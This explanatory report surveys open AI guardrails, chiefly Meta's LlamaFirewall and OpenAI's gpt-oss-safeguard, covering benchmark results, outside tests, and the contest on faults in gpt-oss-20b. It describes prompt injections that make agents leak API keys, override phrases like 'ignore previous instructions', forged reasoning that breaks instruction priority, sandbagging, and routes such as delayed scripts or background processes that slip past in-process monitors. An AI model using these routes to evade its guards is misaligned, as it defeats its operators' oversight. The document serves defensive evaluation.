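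The first guardrail, Prompt Guard 2 (spelled PromptGuard 2 in the LlamaFirewall paper), scans the page before the text reaches the agent's model and scores how closely the text resembles a jailbreak. If the score is above a threshold, LlamaFirewall drops the page. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2 has 86 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model, and takes 92 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens (a few hundred words) on a data-centre processor. The smaller version has 22 million parameters and takes 19 milliseconds.

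PromptGuard 2 detects explicit tricks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions or to play the part of a malicious hacker. A polite request for the keys contains no such trick and may well pass. Meta accepted this gap deliberately. The first Prompt Guard was supposed to detect any text that might divert an agent from its goal, but it raised too many false alarms. A classifier that receives only the text has no information about what the user wants, and a sentence such as "Send the report to this address" can be an attack in one application but a normal message in another.

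AlignmentCheck, the second guardrail, does take the user's request into account. It consists of a prompt with a few worked examples, which LlamaFirewall sends to a large general-purpose model such as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The model receives the original request, a record of the agent's earlier steps, the action the agent has just chosen, and the agent's stated reasoning. It then checks whether the action serves a goal the user never set. Sending API keys to a stranger has nothing to do with filtering users, so AlignmentCheck should flag the action and LlamaFirewall should halt the agent before it sends the message.

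The agent's reasoning often makes this judgement easy. Chennabasappa and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". But an injection could also target the checking model. To reduce that risk, Meta excludes raw tool output from AlignmentCheck's input, although an agent may still repeat an attacker's words in its own reasoning. The prompt instructs the checking model to let an action pass when in doubt.

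These checks take time. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. Maverick took 0.9 seconds to approve the first visit and 1.5 seconds to flag a later visit to a site the user hadn't named. At those speeds, AlignmentCheck would add between 17 and 30 seconds to a 20-step task.

CodeShield, the third guardrail, covers cases where sample code on a web page is insecure even though no attacker planted it. In Chennabasappa and colleagues' example, a popular post recommends adding a visitor's input directly to a database query. A visitor to the finished website could then type query code instead of an email domain and read or change other people's records. This flaw, called SQL injection, is much older than language models and unrelated to prompt injection. PromptGuard 2 does not flag the page because it contains no jailbreak, and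 AlignmentCheck does not flag the agent because it is doing what the developer asked.

CodeShield uses static analysis, which examines code without running it. A quick first pass compares the code with simple patterns in about 60 milliseconds. Anything suspicious goes to a more thorough pass, which takes about 300 milliseconds. In Meta's use, about 90% of inputs need only the first pass. If CodeShield detects the flaw, it rejects the change, and the agent revises the code until it passes, for example by sending the visitor's text to the database separately from the query.

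The paper's own test results contradict its conclusion from this example that unsafe code "never lands". Meta's researchers hand-labelled 50 pieces of model-written code in each of several programming languages as secure or insecure. CodeShield missed 21% of the insecure pieces (79% recall), and 96% of the pieces it flagged were insecure (96% precision). When an agent keeps revising its code until CodeShield accepts it, the agent may have fixed the flaw or may have written a version that no rule matches.

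### Adding a rule

Operators can add their own checks in three ways. The simplest is a regular expression, which describes a pattern in text. For example, `AKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}` matches the letters AKIA followed by 16 capitals or digits, the format of one kind of Amazon cloud access key. Applying this rule to an agent's outgoing messages can stop such a key from leaking, whatever reason the agent gives for sending it.

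Some rules are easier to express in words. For example, an operator can prompt a language model to check whether a plan would share customer data outside the company. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a later pair of open classifiers, also works from a written policy. For generated code, CodeShield accepts rules for Semgrep, a code scanner that matches structure as well as wording, according to Socket, which catalogues software packages. A Semgrep rule can cover every database query built by joining strings, regardless of the variable names.

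Meta hoped that people would share these rules. In Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa compares the framework with Snort and Sigma, established security projects whose users exchange descriptions of known attacks. The comparison is fair for regular expressions and Semgrep rules, which anyone can read and fix, but not for PromptGuard 2, which Meta would have to retrain. Many useful rules also describe one company's keys, customers or procedures, and that company has little reason to publish them.

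### The AgentDojo experiment

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested the two guardrails against prompt injection on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks for agents. They used recordings from the benchmark's public leaderboard instead of running live agents. Ten language models had each attempted every task twice, once under normal conditions and once with malicious instructions planted in the data that their tools returned.

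The researchers ran the guardrails over each recording step by step. If a guardrail flagged an attack that had originally succeeded, they counted the attack as prevented. If it flagged a normal run in which the agent had completed its task, they counted the task as failed. The last two rows below are derived from their figures.

| | No guardrail | PromptGuard 2 (86M) | AlignmentCheck (Maverick) | Both |
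|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 17.63% | 7.53% | 2.89% | 1.75% |
| Tasks completed | 47.73% | 47.01% | 43.09% | 42.68% |
| Share of successful attacks prevented | – | 57% | 84% | 90% |
| Share of completed tasks lost | – | 1.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |

The two guardrails block more attacks together than either does alone, but the attacks they miss overlap more than they would by chance. PromptGuard 2 let through 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and AlignmentCheck let through 16%. If their misses were independent, only 7% would get past both, for an attack success rate of 1.2%. The measured rate was nearly 50% higher.

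Using both guardrails costs about one in nine or ten of the tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed. Per 1,000 normal tasks, the number completed falls from 477 to 427. Per 1,000 attacked tasks, the number of successful attacks falls from 176 to 18. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how common attacks are and how much damage they do. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that contain an attack, $V$ the value of a completed task and $H$ the harm from a successful attack. The guardrails are then worth having if

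$$p \times 0.1588 \times H > (1-p) \times 0.0505 \times V$$

If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, using PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 318 times as much harm as a completed task does good. For PromptGuard 2 alone, the threshold is 71. Adding AlignmentCheck to PromptGuard 2 prevents another 58 attacks per 1,000 attacked tasks but results in 43 fewer completed tasks per 1,000 normal ones, so adding it is worthwhile only if the ratio of harm to good exceeds about 750.

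An agent that moves money or handles private keys could easily exceed that threshold, whereas one that summarises public web pages might not. Meta likewise recommends full alignment checks for applications with high security needs. The calculation leaves out computing costs and delay, and it treats a blocked task as a total loss, although a user could often approve the action and let the agent continue.

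It also assumes that real attacks resemble those in the benchmark. All the attacked recordings used one style of injection, and Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that PromptGuard 2 alone may not suffice against others. Recordings also can't show how an agent would respond to a guardrail. If a guardrail had dropped a page during a live run, the agent might have found another source and finished the task, so the true loss in completed tasks could be lower.

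Meta also tested the larger PromptGuard 2 on the private benchmark of English jailbreaks. With the threshold set so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, it caught 97.5% of attacks, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. Meta tested AlignmentCheck on the 600 published scenarios, half of them attacks, in a simulated environment with smartphone-like apps. With Maverick as the checking model, it caught more than 83% of the attacks and flagged 2.5% of the harmless runs.

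Smaller checking models raised many more false alarms, which is a problem for operators who cannot afford to run a large one. In one published example, an attacker diverts an agent from a shopping task to a list of saved apartments. All six Llama models that Meta tried as checkers flagged the change, but the explanation from the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, described a failed product search and did not mention the apartments.

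### Tests by outsiders

Other researchers got much worse results from PromptGuard 2. *AlignSentinel* (2026) tested it on agents in several fields. PromptGuard 2 wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless inputs, but depending on the field, it missed 95% to 100% of injections that came directly from the user's side and 70% to 100% of those that arrived through tools.

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, reports a similar pattern. PromptGuard 2 caught 11.9% of the risky prompts in a set of more than 63,000 prompts in 133 languages. Its false positive rate was about 2%, calculated from the precision given in the paper. It caught 24.9% of the risky prompts in a smaller set adapted from five public benchmarks.

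Both papers introduce a competing detector, so the researchers had an interest in PromptGuard 2 doing badly. Ant Group's tests also go beyond PromptGuard 2's purpose, which is to detect explicit jailbreak techniques. They include requests for malicious code and attempts to waste computing power, which may contain no jailbreak. Nearly half of the original examples in the smaller set come from a benchmark of harmful user requests. Many of these should not trigger PromptGuard 2.

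That explains much of the gap between 97.5% and 11.9%, but the low figures still matter. When Meta released PromptGuard 2, SecurityWeek described it as an improved detector of both jailbreaks and prompt injections. An operator who relied on that description and installed only that model would leave the agent open to most injections written in ordinary language. Even the LlamaFirewall paper recommends AlignmentCheck for these.

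Trendyol, a large Turkish online retailer, tested LlamaFirewall because it was considering language models for its programmers' tools. *When the Firewall Fails* (Claremont Graduate University, 2025) reports that the guardrails blocked only about half of the retailer's 100 attack inputs. CodeShield also approved a small web application that contained an SQL injection flaw, the kind of error in Meta's own demonstration. Trendyol's engineers were trying to get past the guardrails, so their figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed. Trendyol had no part in building LlamaFirewall, but it found these gaps and reported them to Meta on 5 May 2025, within a week of the framework's release.

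Llama Guard 4 may be worse at judging text than Llama Guard 3, the model it replaced. Wang and Li compared the two on several public collections, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number out of 100. Llama Guard 4 averaged 72.4 on English prompts and 60.3 on English responses, while Llama Guard 3 averaged 76.2 and 62.2. The newer model also averaged lower on Chinese prompts and responses. Wang and Li were promoting their own guard model, but that gives them no obvious reason to favour one Llama Guard over the other. Their tests contained no images, although image classification is the main feature that Llama Guard 4 added. An operator who only needs to filter text might still have done better to keep Llama Guard 3.

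These tests used fixed sets of attacks. Adaptive attacks have succeeded far more often, in the worst cases evading the detector every time. Attackers can also use published detectors to help them defeat private ones.

### Actions that no guardrail checks

A guardrail can stop an action only if the action passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect on a computer. For each of eight arrangements of security controls, it identifies which paths the controls would check.

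Working from its documentation, researchers class LlamaFirewall as a control that runs inside the agent's own process. Such controls check five of the 15 paths: tools that run within the agent's software, programs it launches, and three kinds of call to a separate tool server. They may also check work the agent hands to another agent, depending on how the operator has connected the two. The other nine paths bypass them, including direct network connections, scheduled jobs, and background processes that outlast the call that started them.

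In the earlier example, LlamaFirewall could stop the agent from sending the API keys with an email tool. But the agent might instead write a script that waits an hour and then opens its own connection to the attacker's server. CodeShield might reject the script, and AlignmentCheck might flag the reasoning behind it. If both let it through, neither would check the connection an hour later.

Toyoda and colleagues tested all eight arrangements with real software but did not test LlamaFirewall. For the in-process arrangement, they used the built-in policy engine of Pi, an agent harness, and recorded what happened from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The engine checked the agent's tool calls, but file writes, new processes, direct network connections and access to stored credentials bypassed it in every run. The test actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so the results for the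 other 11 rest on analysis. The study also measured only whether a control checked an action, not whether it decided correctly.

A control in the kernel could in principle check 13 of the paths. But it works with file names and network addresses and has no record of the user's request, so it couldn't distinguish a relevant email from a stolen one. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two positions. Chennabasappa and colleagues call LlamaFirewall a "final layer of defense", but an operator who takes this literally leaves more than half the paths unguarded.

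### What happened to outside reports

Outsiders have inspected Meta's tools. Besides the tests above, *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) uses AlignmentCheck to represent detection in a comparison of defences for agents. But few of these findings seem to have led to fixes.

The public repository handled less of this traffic than one might expect. According to Ecosyste.ms, by early 2025 it had about 2,900 stars, five open issues, and 278 changes from 32 contributors. The service's page *GitHub / meta-llama/PurpleLlama issues and pull requests* shows that in September 2024, after nine months, the numbering had reached only 53. Some of the latest entries were irrelevant, such as a request to write a sales email about a watch. In one of the serious entries, a user asked for a dataset for benchmarking Prompt Guard, the kind of material an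 inspector would need.

The reports that attracted attention came by other routes. In late July 2024, researchers disclosed that the first Prompt Guard was itself vulnerable to prompt injection. OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) classifies the case as a hazard, because nobody had reported actual harm, and notes that mitigation was under way. Nine months later, Meta released PromptGuard 2, which splits text into tokens differently to resist known evasion tactics. The change probably addresses the 2024 report, at least in part, although the LlamaFirewall paper doesn't mention that report. If so, all five steps of the inspection chain were possible for this fault, but only for operators who replaced the old model with the new one.

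Trendyol's report ended differently, with Meta closing it as "informative" by 3 June 2025 and paying no reward, according to Cyber Security News. Companies that run reward programmes commonly use this label for reports that contain useful information but don't require a specific fix. Meta had a reason to use it, since every classifier misses some inputs and a company that treated each miss as a vulnerability would never finish fixing them. Still, the decision left Trendyol's findings without a public fix or a date for one, and outsiders can't check whether Meta saved the examples for the next round of training.

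Meta published a new version of the LlamaFirewall package on 29 May 2025, between Trendyol's report and its closure, but nothing connects the release to the report. Meta had published 12 versions in the seven days up to the launch a month earlier. The new version, 1.0.3, was still the latest in piwheels' *llamafirewall*, a release list, when that list was last updated on 13 May 2026.

The package list doesn't show all maintenance, because Meta can change the repository or replace a model's weights without publishing a new package. It may also have improved its internal copy. But an operator who installs LlamaFirewall in the usual way gets the latest published package, which throughout that period was the version from May 2025.

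### Maintenance after Meta changed its strategy

In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, a closed model that succeeded the Llama series. The last LlamaFirewall package had come out more than ten months earlier, while Meta was still publicly committed to Llama, so the dates don't support blaming the change of strategy for the lack of updates. At most, the new strategy gave Meta another reason not to resume work that had already slowed down, because a company that no longer publishes its best models has less incentive to maintain guardrails for other people's copies of them.

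Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. piwheels' list ends three months earlier, so it does not show whether the new model led Meta to resume work on LlamaFirewall. Operators of Muse Glimmer need guardrails just as Llama operators did, and Chennabasappa told Help Net Security that the framework works with any AI system, open or closed, that lets developers add security checks.

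Meanwhile, people were still using the older tools. *SingGuard-NSFA* reports about 943,000 Hugging Face downloads for PromptGuard 2 as of July 2026, and about 5.3 million for Llama Guard 3, which dates from 2024. Automated systems may download the same model many times, so the number of operators is certainly smaller. But every operator depends on someone to respond when researchers publish a new way to bypass these models.

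If Meta stopped maintaining LlamaFirewall, some parts would be easier than others for outsiders to keep up to date. AlignmentCheck is mostly a prompt, so an operator can run it on a newer, more capable model. In Meta's tests, more capable models generally produced more detections and fewer false alarms. Programmers can keep adding rules to CodeShield under its MIT licence. PromptGuard 2 is the hardest part for outsiders to maintain, because they lack the synthetic attacks and red-team findings Meta trained it on.

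## OpenAI's open safety classifiers and public red-teaming contest

OpenAI's open guard models, gpt-oss-safeguard, are in one respect easier for outsiders to repair than PromptGuard 2, because operators supply the rules as text and can change them without any training. OpenAI built the models from gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models released on 5 August 2025, six years after withholding the larger versions of GPT-2. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory.

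OpenAI twice asked outsiders to inspect these models. In August it offered prizes for finding new faults in gpt-oss-20b. In October it released the guard models as a research preview and worked with the non-profit ROOST to collect feedback from users.

### The contest

The contest ran on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, a copy of the contest page that participants kept, gives the rules. Entrants had three weeks, until 26 August, to submit up to five previously unreported faults. They could use any method except retraining the model or altering its weights, so they could study the weights as well as send prompts. For each fault, they had to supply the prompts, the outputs and a way to reproduce it. Each team also had to explain its methods. The suggested topics included deception, sabotage, leaks of secret data and sandbagging, which means hiding an ability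 during a test.

Seven judges scored each fault from 0 to 10 on severity, the number of people it could affect, novelty, reproducibility and the insight behind the method. Three of them worked at OpenAI, and the others included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The ten winning teams received $50,000 each.

The contest's scoring favoured finding new faults over fixing known ones. A severe fault that someone had already reported scored zero for novelty, and entrants received no points for proposing a fix. The contest opened on the day OpenAI released the weights, so attackers got the model at the same time as entrants. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, described the contest as another evolution in how the field evaluates models alongside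 rapid product releases.

More than 5,900 people took part, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), an announcement by MCML, a German research centre whose team placed in the top 20. Most probably submitted nothing, since MCML and Holistic AI, a company that won one of the ten prizes, both report a little over 600 ranked entries or teams. Split evenly among that many teams, the prize fund would come to about $830 each, which is very little for three weeks of security research.

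### What happened to the findings

Several entries concerned the way gpt-oss-20b reasons about safety before it answers. MCML's team studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on this reasoning. Nils Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes how another team used forged reasoning to bypass the model's order of priority among instructions. Durner, who received an honourable mention, found that the model followed that order unreliably and behaved inconsistently when it appeared to recognise a test. Holistic AI tested the model as part of an agent.

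Teams published their write-ups on Kaggle, and the prizewinners and honourable mentions presented their work at a closing workshop in October. Other researchers could therefore repeat the attacks and build on them. OpenAI's stated aim was for the results to shape the next generation of alignment tools and safety benchmarks.

No finding from the contest is known to have led to a change in gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard about three weeks after the workshop, but neither the announcement nor the technical report mentions the contest. OpenAI may have used the findings privately in later models. The contest paid for people to inspect the model and to find and report flaws, but there is no sign of a fix that those who had already downloaded gpt-oss-20b could install.

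### How the guard models read a policy

Companies usually train a guard model on thousands of examples that people labelled safe or unsafe. The labellers follow a written policy, but the model never receives it and has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common. If the policy changes, someone must collect and label new examples and retrain the model.

gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy and the content together every time it runs. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a video-game forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum's moderators would write a policy that defines cheating and describes which posts break the rules. They would put this text in the system message, the part of the prompt that the operator controls, and put each post in the user message. The model writes out its reasoning in one channel and its verdict in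 another. If the moderators later decide to allow cheats in single-player games, they can add a sentence to the policy and run the model again.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with ROOST, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples, and avoiding vague words such as "usually". The examples should include both violations and permitted posts that resemble them. The model can handle a policy of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. Operators can ask for a bare 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or a verdict with a short rationale.

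OpenAI first developed this method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The open models come in two sizes, 20b and 120b, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The release does not include the experts' labels, so outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's training.

### The cost in speed

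A language model has to run once for every token it writes. If a guard model writes 100 tokens of reasoning and then a one-token verdict, it runs 101 times in sequence, whereas an ordinary classifier runs once. The guard models are also much larger than most classifiers. Microsoft's catalogue page for *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, the smaller guard model, lists 21 billion parameters, of which the model uses 3.6 billion at a time. The larger version of PromptGuard 2, an ordinary classifier, has 86 million.

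OpenAI published no response times, but it acknowledged that the models take too much time and computing power to check everything on a large platform. In some of its own recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of all computing. To limit the cost, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers and sends only the content they select to Safety Reasoner, which therefore can't catch anything the classifiers discard. If the classifiers select 95% of harmful posts and Safety Reasoner recognises 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%.

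OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user carries on, and intervenes if the model finds something unsafe. This works better for a forum, where moderators can take a post down a few seconds later, than for an agent, because a payment the agent has already made may be impossible to reverse.

### How accurate they are

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the guard models with several others. In the internal test, a model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if every verdict was right. The other two columns give F1 scores on public datasets.

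| Model | All policies right | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7 | 75.9 |

The extra training clearly helped, since each guard model beat the gpt-oss model it came from on all three tests. Model size made little difference. The internal scores look low partly because a model has to judge every policy correctly for a text to count as correct. If each text came with ten policies and the errors were independent, a model that judged each policy correctly 92.6% of the time would get all ten right only 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't calculate the accuracy per policy. It also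 did not release its best model, and warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard.

Researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne tested the models on harder policies in *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026). They paired 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty and asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. At the lowest level, each rule stands alone. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, such as a forum allowing users to share cheats for single-player games. The top level restates the rules in invented terminology, so that a model can't rely on prior knowledge of safety policies. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right.

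| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

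Exact match is a harsh standard when each conversation breaks about six rules, and a forum that only has to keep or delete a post could tolerate some mistakes in the list. But the guard models made large errors. Once the policy contained exceptions, the larger model's answers differed from the answer key on just over half of the rules marked as broken in either. When the model was given one rule at a time, with the relevant context already arranged, the disagreement fell to 13.6%. This suggests that the model can apply a single rule reasonably well but has trouble working out how about 29 rules fit together. Checking the rules separately takes 29 runs for an average policy, and the model is already slow.

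These policies were also longer than OpenAI recommends. The exceptions and conditions alone added about 1,200 tokens, or roughly 95 per rule, so a 600-token policy would have room for about six such rules. Language models wrote and labelled the test material, and human experts agreed with a little over 90% of the labels they checked. Some of the answers that Zhang and colleagues counted as wrong may therefore have been right. Labelling errors can't explain a fall from 38.6% to 2.0%, because GPT-5.5 was scored against the same labels and fell only to 35.3%.

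*Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20b against jailbreaks, using a policy based on Llama Guard's 14 categories of harm. The model resisted the attacks better than Llama Guard did, but worse than the paper's own method. The experiment used Llama Guard to judge the results, and it tested a fixed list of categories, not the custom policies OpenAI designed its models for.

### What ROOST does

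ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) had $27 million in funding, according to McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. It worked with OpenAI for months before the release to find out what developers needed, test the models and write the documentation. On release day, it opened the ROOST Model Community, where people who use open models for moderation share test results, advice and feedback through a public repository.

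ROOST also maintains Osprey, an open-source program that applies an operator's rules to events on a platform. Osprey can handle a banned keyword with a simple rule and call gpt-oss-safeguard only for ambiguous posts, then log which rule called the model, the policy category and the model's rationale. At a hackathon ROOST held with OpenAI and Hugging Face, 75 participants compared versions of policies, connected the models to existing systems and tried to jailbreak them.

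ROOST strengthens the reporting step by giving users a place to share their findings. LlamaFirewall had no similar place, and Trendyol had sent its report only to Meta. But ROOST helped develop and launch the models, so its endorsement is not an independent assessment. It also can't repeat OpenAI's training, although its members can fix a policy that produces bad verdicts and share the new text.

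In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) added ready-made policies to this shared stock, on subjects such as dangerous challenges and violent role-play. A developer can read these policies and rewrite any definition they disagree with, which isn't possible with the categories built into an ordinary guard model.

*A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST's launch statement, promised that the technology "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That protects small platforms from a supplier that later decides to withdraw it, but it also means that OpenAI can't withdraw a version with a serious fault.

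### The "false sense of security" objection

*OpenAI's new safety tools are designed to make AI models harder to jailbreak* (Nolan, 2025), published in Fortune a week after the release, reported that some experts expected the models to help attackers and give businesses a false sense of security. David Krueger, who works on AI safety at the research institute Mila, said that publishing the models would make it easier to develop ways around these classifiers and similar safeguards. An attacker with the weights can use a program to try hundreds of thousands of prompts, and those that get past the classifier sometimes work against closed models too.

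Other experts Nolan interviewed accepted the risk. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected "short-term pain" but stronger defences in the long term. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said his group had accidentally found a method that bypassed every major developer's safeguards about 95% of the time. He argued that determined attackers will get through anyway, so it is useful to give developers tools that stop the less determined ones. This argument applies much better to a forum that mostly deals with careless or impulsive users than to a bank whose AI agent can move money.

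OpenAI referred Fortune to its announcement and technical report. The best reply in those documents is that operators can inspect and change the policy. An attacker who downloads the model doesn't automatically get the policy a particular business uses, and the business can revise it in minutes. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the model is the public method and the policy is a little like the key, though a weak one, because an outsider can guess most of a forum's cheating policy and test a post against many plausible versions.

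Changing the policy also does not protect against text that makes the model ignore the policy altogether. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the system message over the user message, but contest entrants had broken this order of priority in gpt-oss-20b. In the technical report's tests of this order in ordinary chats, the guard models often did worse than the original models, and OpenAI wrote that more research was needed to understand why.

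| Test of the order of priority | gpt-oss-120b | safeguard-120b | gpt-oss-20b | safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resists a hijack in the user message | 78.0% | 72.8% | 63.9% | 51.2% |
| Withholds a phrase that the system message forbids | 91.2% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 64.2% |
| Keeps the system message secret | 83.2% | 99.3% | 88.1% | 86.7% |

OpenAI considers these results less important for gpt-oss-safeguard because end users aren't supposed to chat with it. But in the recommended set-up, the policy is in the system message and the content to check is in the user message. A hostile user who wrote that content would control the lower-priority message, as in these tests. OpenAI reported no test that measured how often such an attack would change a verdict.

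Cisco, which sells security products, concluded from its own tests that no open-weight model gives adequate protection over a long conversation without additional controls. Like OpenAI's tests of chat, Cisco's tests are more relevant to attacks against a model than to its accuracy as a classifier.

The warning about false security applies even without attackers. A moderator who edits a policy may assume that the guard now follows it. In the SafePyramid tests, the larger model perfectly applied a whole policy with exceptions in only one case in 50. OpenAI warns in its guide that adding policies to a prompt causes small but meaningful losses of accuracy. An operator can check for these errors by running the model on a few hundred labelled posts after every edit. Mavroudis thought the models would probably be useful to small businesses that can't train their own, but those businesses may not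 have labelled posts either.

Nolan also quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who feared that industry would adopt OpenAI's view of what counts as safe. The reply that policies are editable is strongest against this concern, because each operator can write its own definitions. It is weaker if most operators use the ready-made definitions unedited.

### Whether readable reasons explain a verdict

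Developers who use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models can see the text that the model writes before its verdict. OpenAI's technical report cautions that this text may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was supposed to apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases gpt-oss-safeguard open source models for flexible AI safety* therefore overstates the models' transparency when it says that developers "can see exactly how the models make decisions".

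*ConsisGuard* (2026) proposes two standards for a guard model's reasoning: it should apply the policy correctly, and the verdict should follow from it. A moderator can check both by reading. For example, if the model applies a multiplayer-only ban on cheating to a single-player game, the moderator can spot the mistake and perhaps reword the rule. But the moderator can't tell by reading whether the reasoning produced the verdict, because the model may have chosen an answer first and then written a plausible argument for it. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that guard models often present their reasoning as an explanation, but that their developers generally don't test whether it is faithful.

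Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, investigated this in GuardReasoner, another open guard model that reasons before it answers. Na had the model write new reasoning for the same inputs several times and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original for only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple detector to read the verdict from the model's internal state at the end of the reasoning, then applied it to earlier points. The detector's confidence that an input was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. In a separate experiment, a small language model scored 81.35 when trained to reason first and 81.42 when trained to give only the verdict.

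The stable verdicts don't show that the written reasoning is for show, because a model that relied on its reasoning could also reach the same verdict each time. The internal states are better evidence that GuardReasoner settled on its verdict early. But GuardReasoner was trained on reasoning that its developers had prepared to support a known label, and it applies a fixed definition of harm. gpt-oss-safeguard has to work through a policy it may never have seen before, and OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the reasoning in training. Na also expects reasoning to help more when rules interact. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5.5, which did much better with more reasoning on policies with invented terminology but hardly any better on those with separate rules. The written reasoning may well help determine the verdict on complicated policies, where gpt-oss-safeguard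 also makes most of its mistakes.

A model can nevertheless give a convincing explanation for a verdict it reached without any written reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that reaches its verdict without writing anything out and can produce the reasoning afterwards on request. Its explanations closely resembled those of the model that had taught it, with similarity in meaning of 0.83 to 0.89, but they could not have influenced the verdict because they were written after it.

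The short rationales that operators can request from gpt-oss-safeguard have a similar limitation. In its guide, OpenAI tells operators to ask the model for a decision and then a brief justification. A moderator who reads that justification in Osprey's log while reviewing a user's appeal against a deleted post may find it persuasive even when the decision is wrong.

Operators can learn more by experiment. If the model's output cites rule 4 as the rule a post broke, they can delete rule 4 from the policy and run the model again. If the verdict stays the same and no other rule covers the post, rule 4 did not decide it. They can also change the one detail on which the stated reasoning depends, such as whether a game is multiplayer. Each test requires another slow run, so operators would probably reserve them for appeals and a sample of ordinary verdicts. Because the weights are open, operators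 can run these tests without OpenAI's permission, and researchers can examine the model's internal states, as Na did with GuardReasoner.

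## Scanning model files for malicious code

An operator who downloads gpt-oss-safeguard, or any other model, has to load its file before running it. Files in some formats can contain code that runs during loading and gives an attacker control of the computer. A guardrail can't prevent this, because the code runs before the model receives its first prompt. To reduce the risk, developers share scanners that check files for dangerous instructions, and a file format called Safetensors that doesn't store executable code.

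### How loading a file can run code

A model consists mostly of numbers, but programmers usually handle it as a Python object that also contains its structure and settings. Python's standard way to save an object is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out in order when someone loads the file. Most of the instructions do routine things, such as create a list or add a number to it. But an instruction can also make Python import a function by name or call it.

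*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless example, an imaginary library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. The model's pickle file contains the name of a function, `read_weights_to_tensor`, and a filename. When Python loads the pickle file, it imports the function, calls it with the filename, and puts the returned numbers into the model.

Pickle lets a file name any function to run when the file is loaded. A file that names `print` and gives it the input "hello" would display "hello". An attacker would choose a function that runs system commands. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, and they have found pickle models on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave the attacker remote access to the victim's machine. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, still uses pickle to save them by default.

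### Lists of forbidden and permitted functions

Tencent's A.I.G checks the software around a model, whereas scanners such as picklescan read the model file itself. They read a pickle file's instructions without executing them and compare the functions the file names with a list. Matthieu Maitre started picklescan as an open-source project. Hugging Face, which had an internal version of the same tool, began working with him in partnership with Microsoft. Hugging Face now scans pickle files on its site with picklescan and shows visitors the results. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, also scans several other formats.

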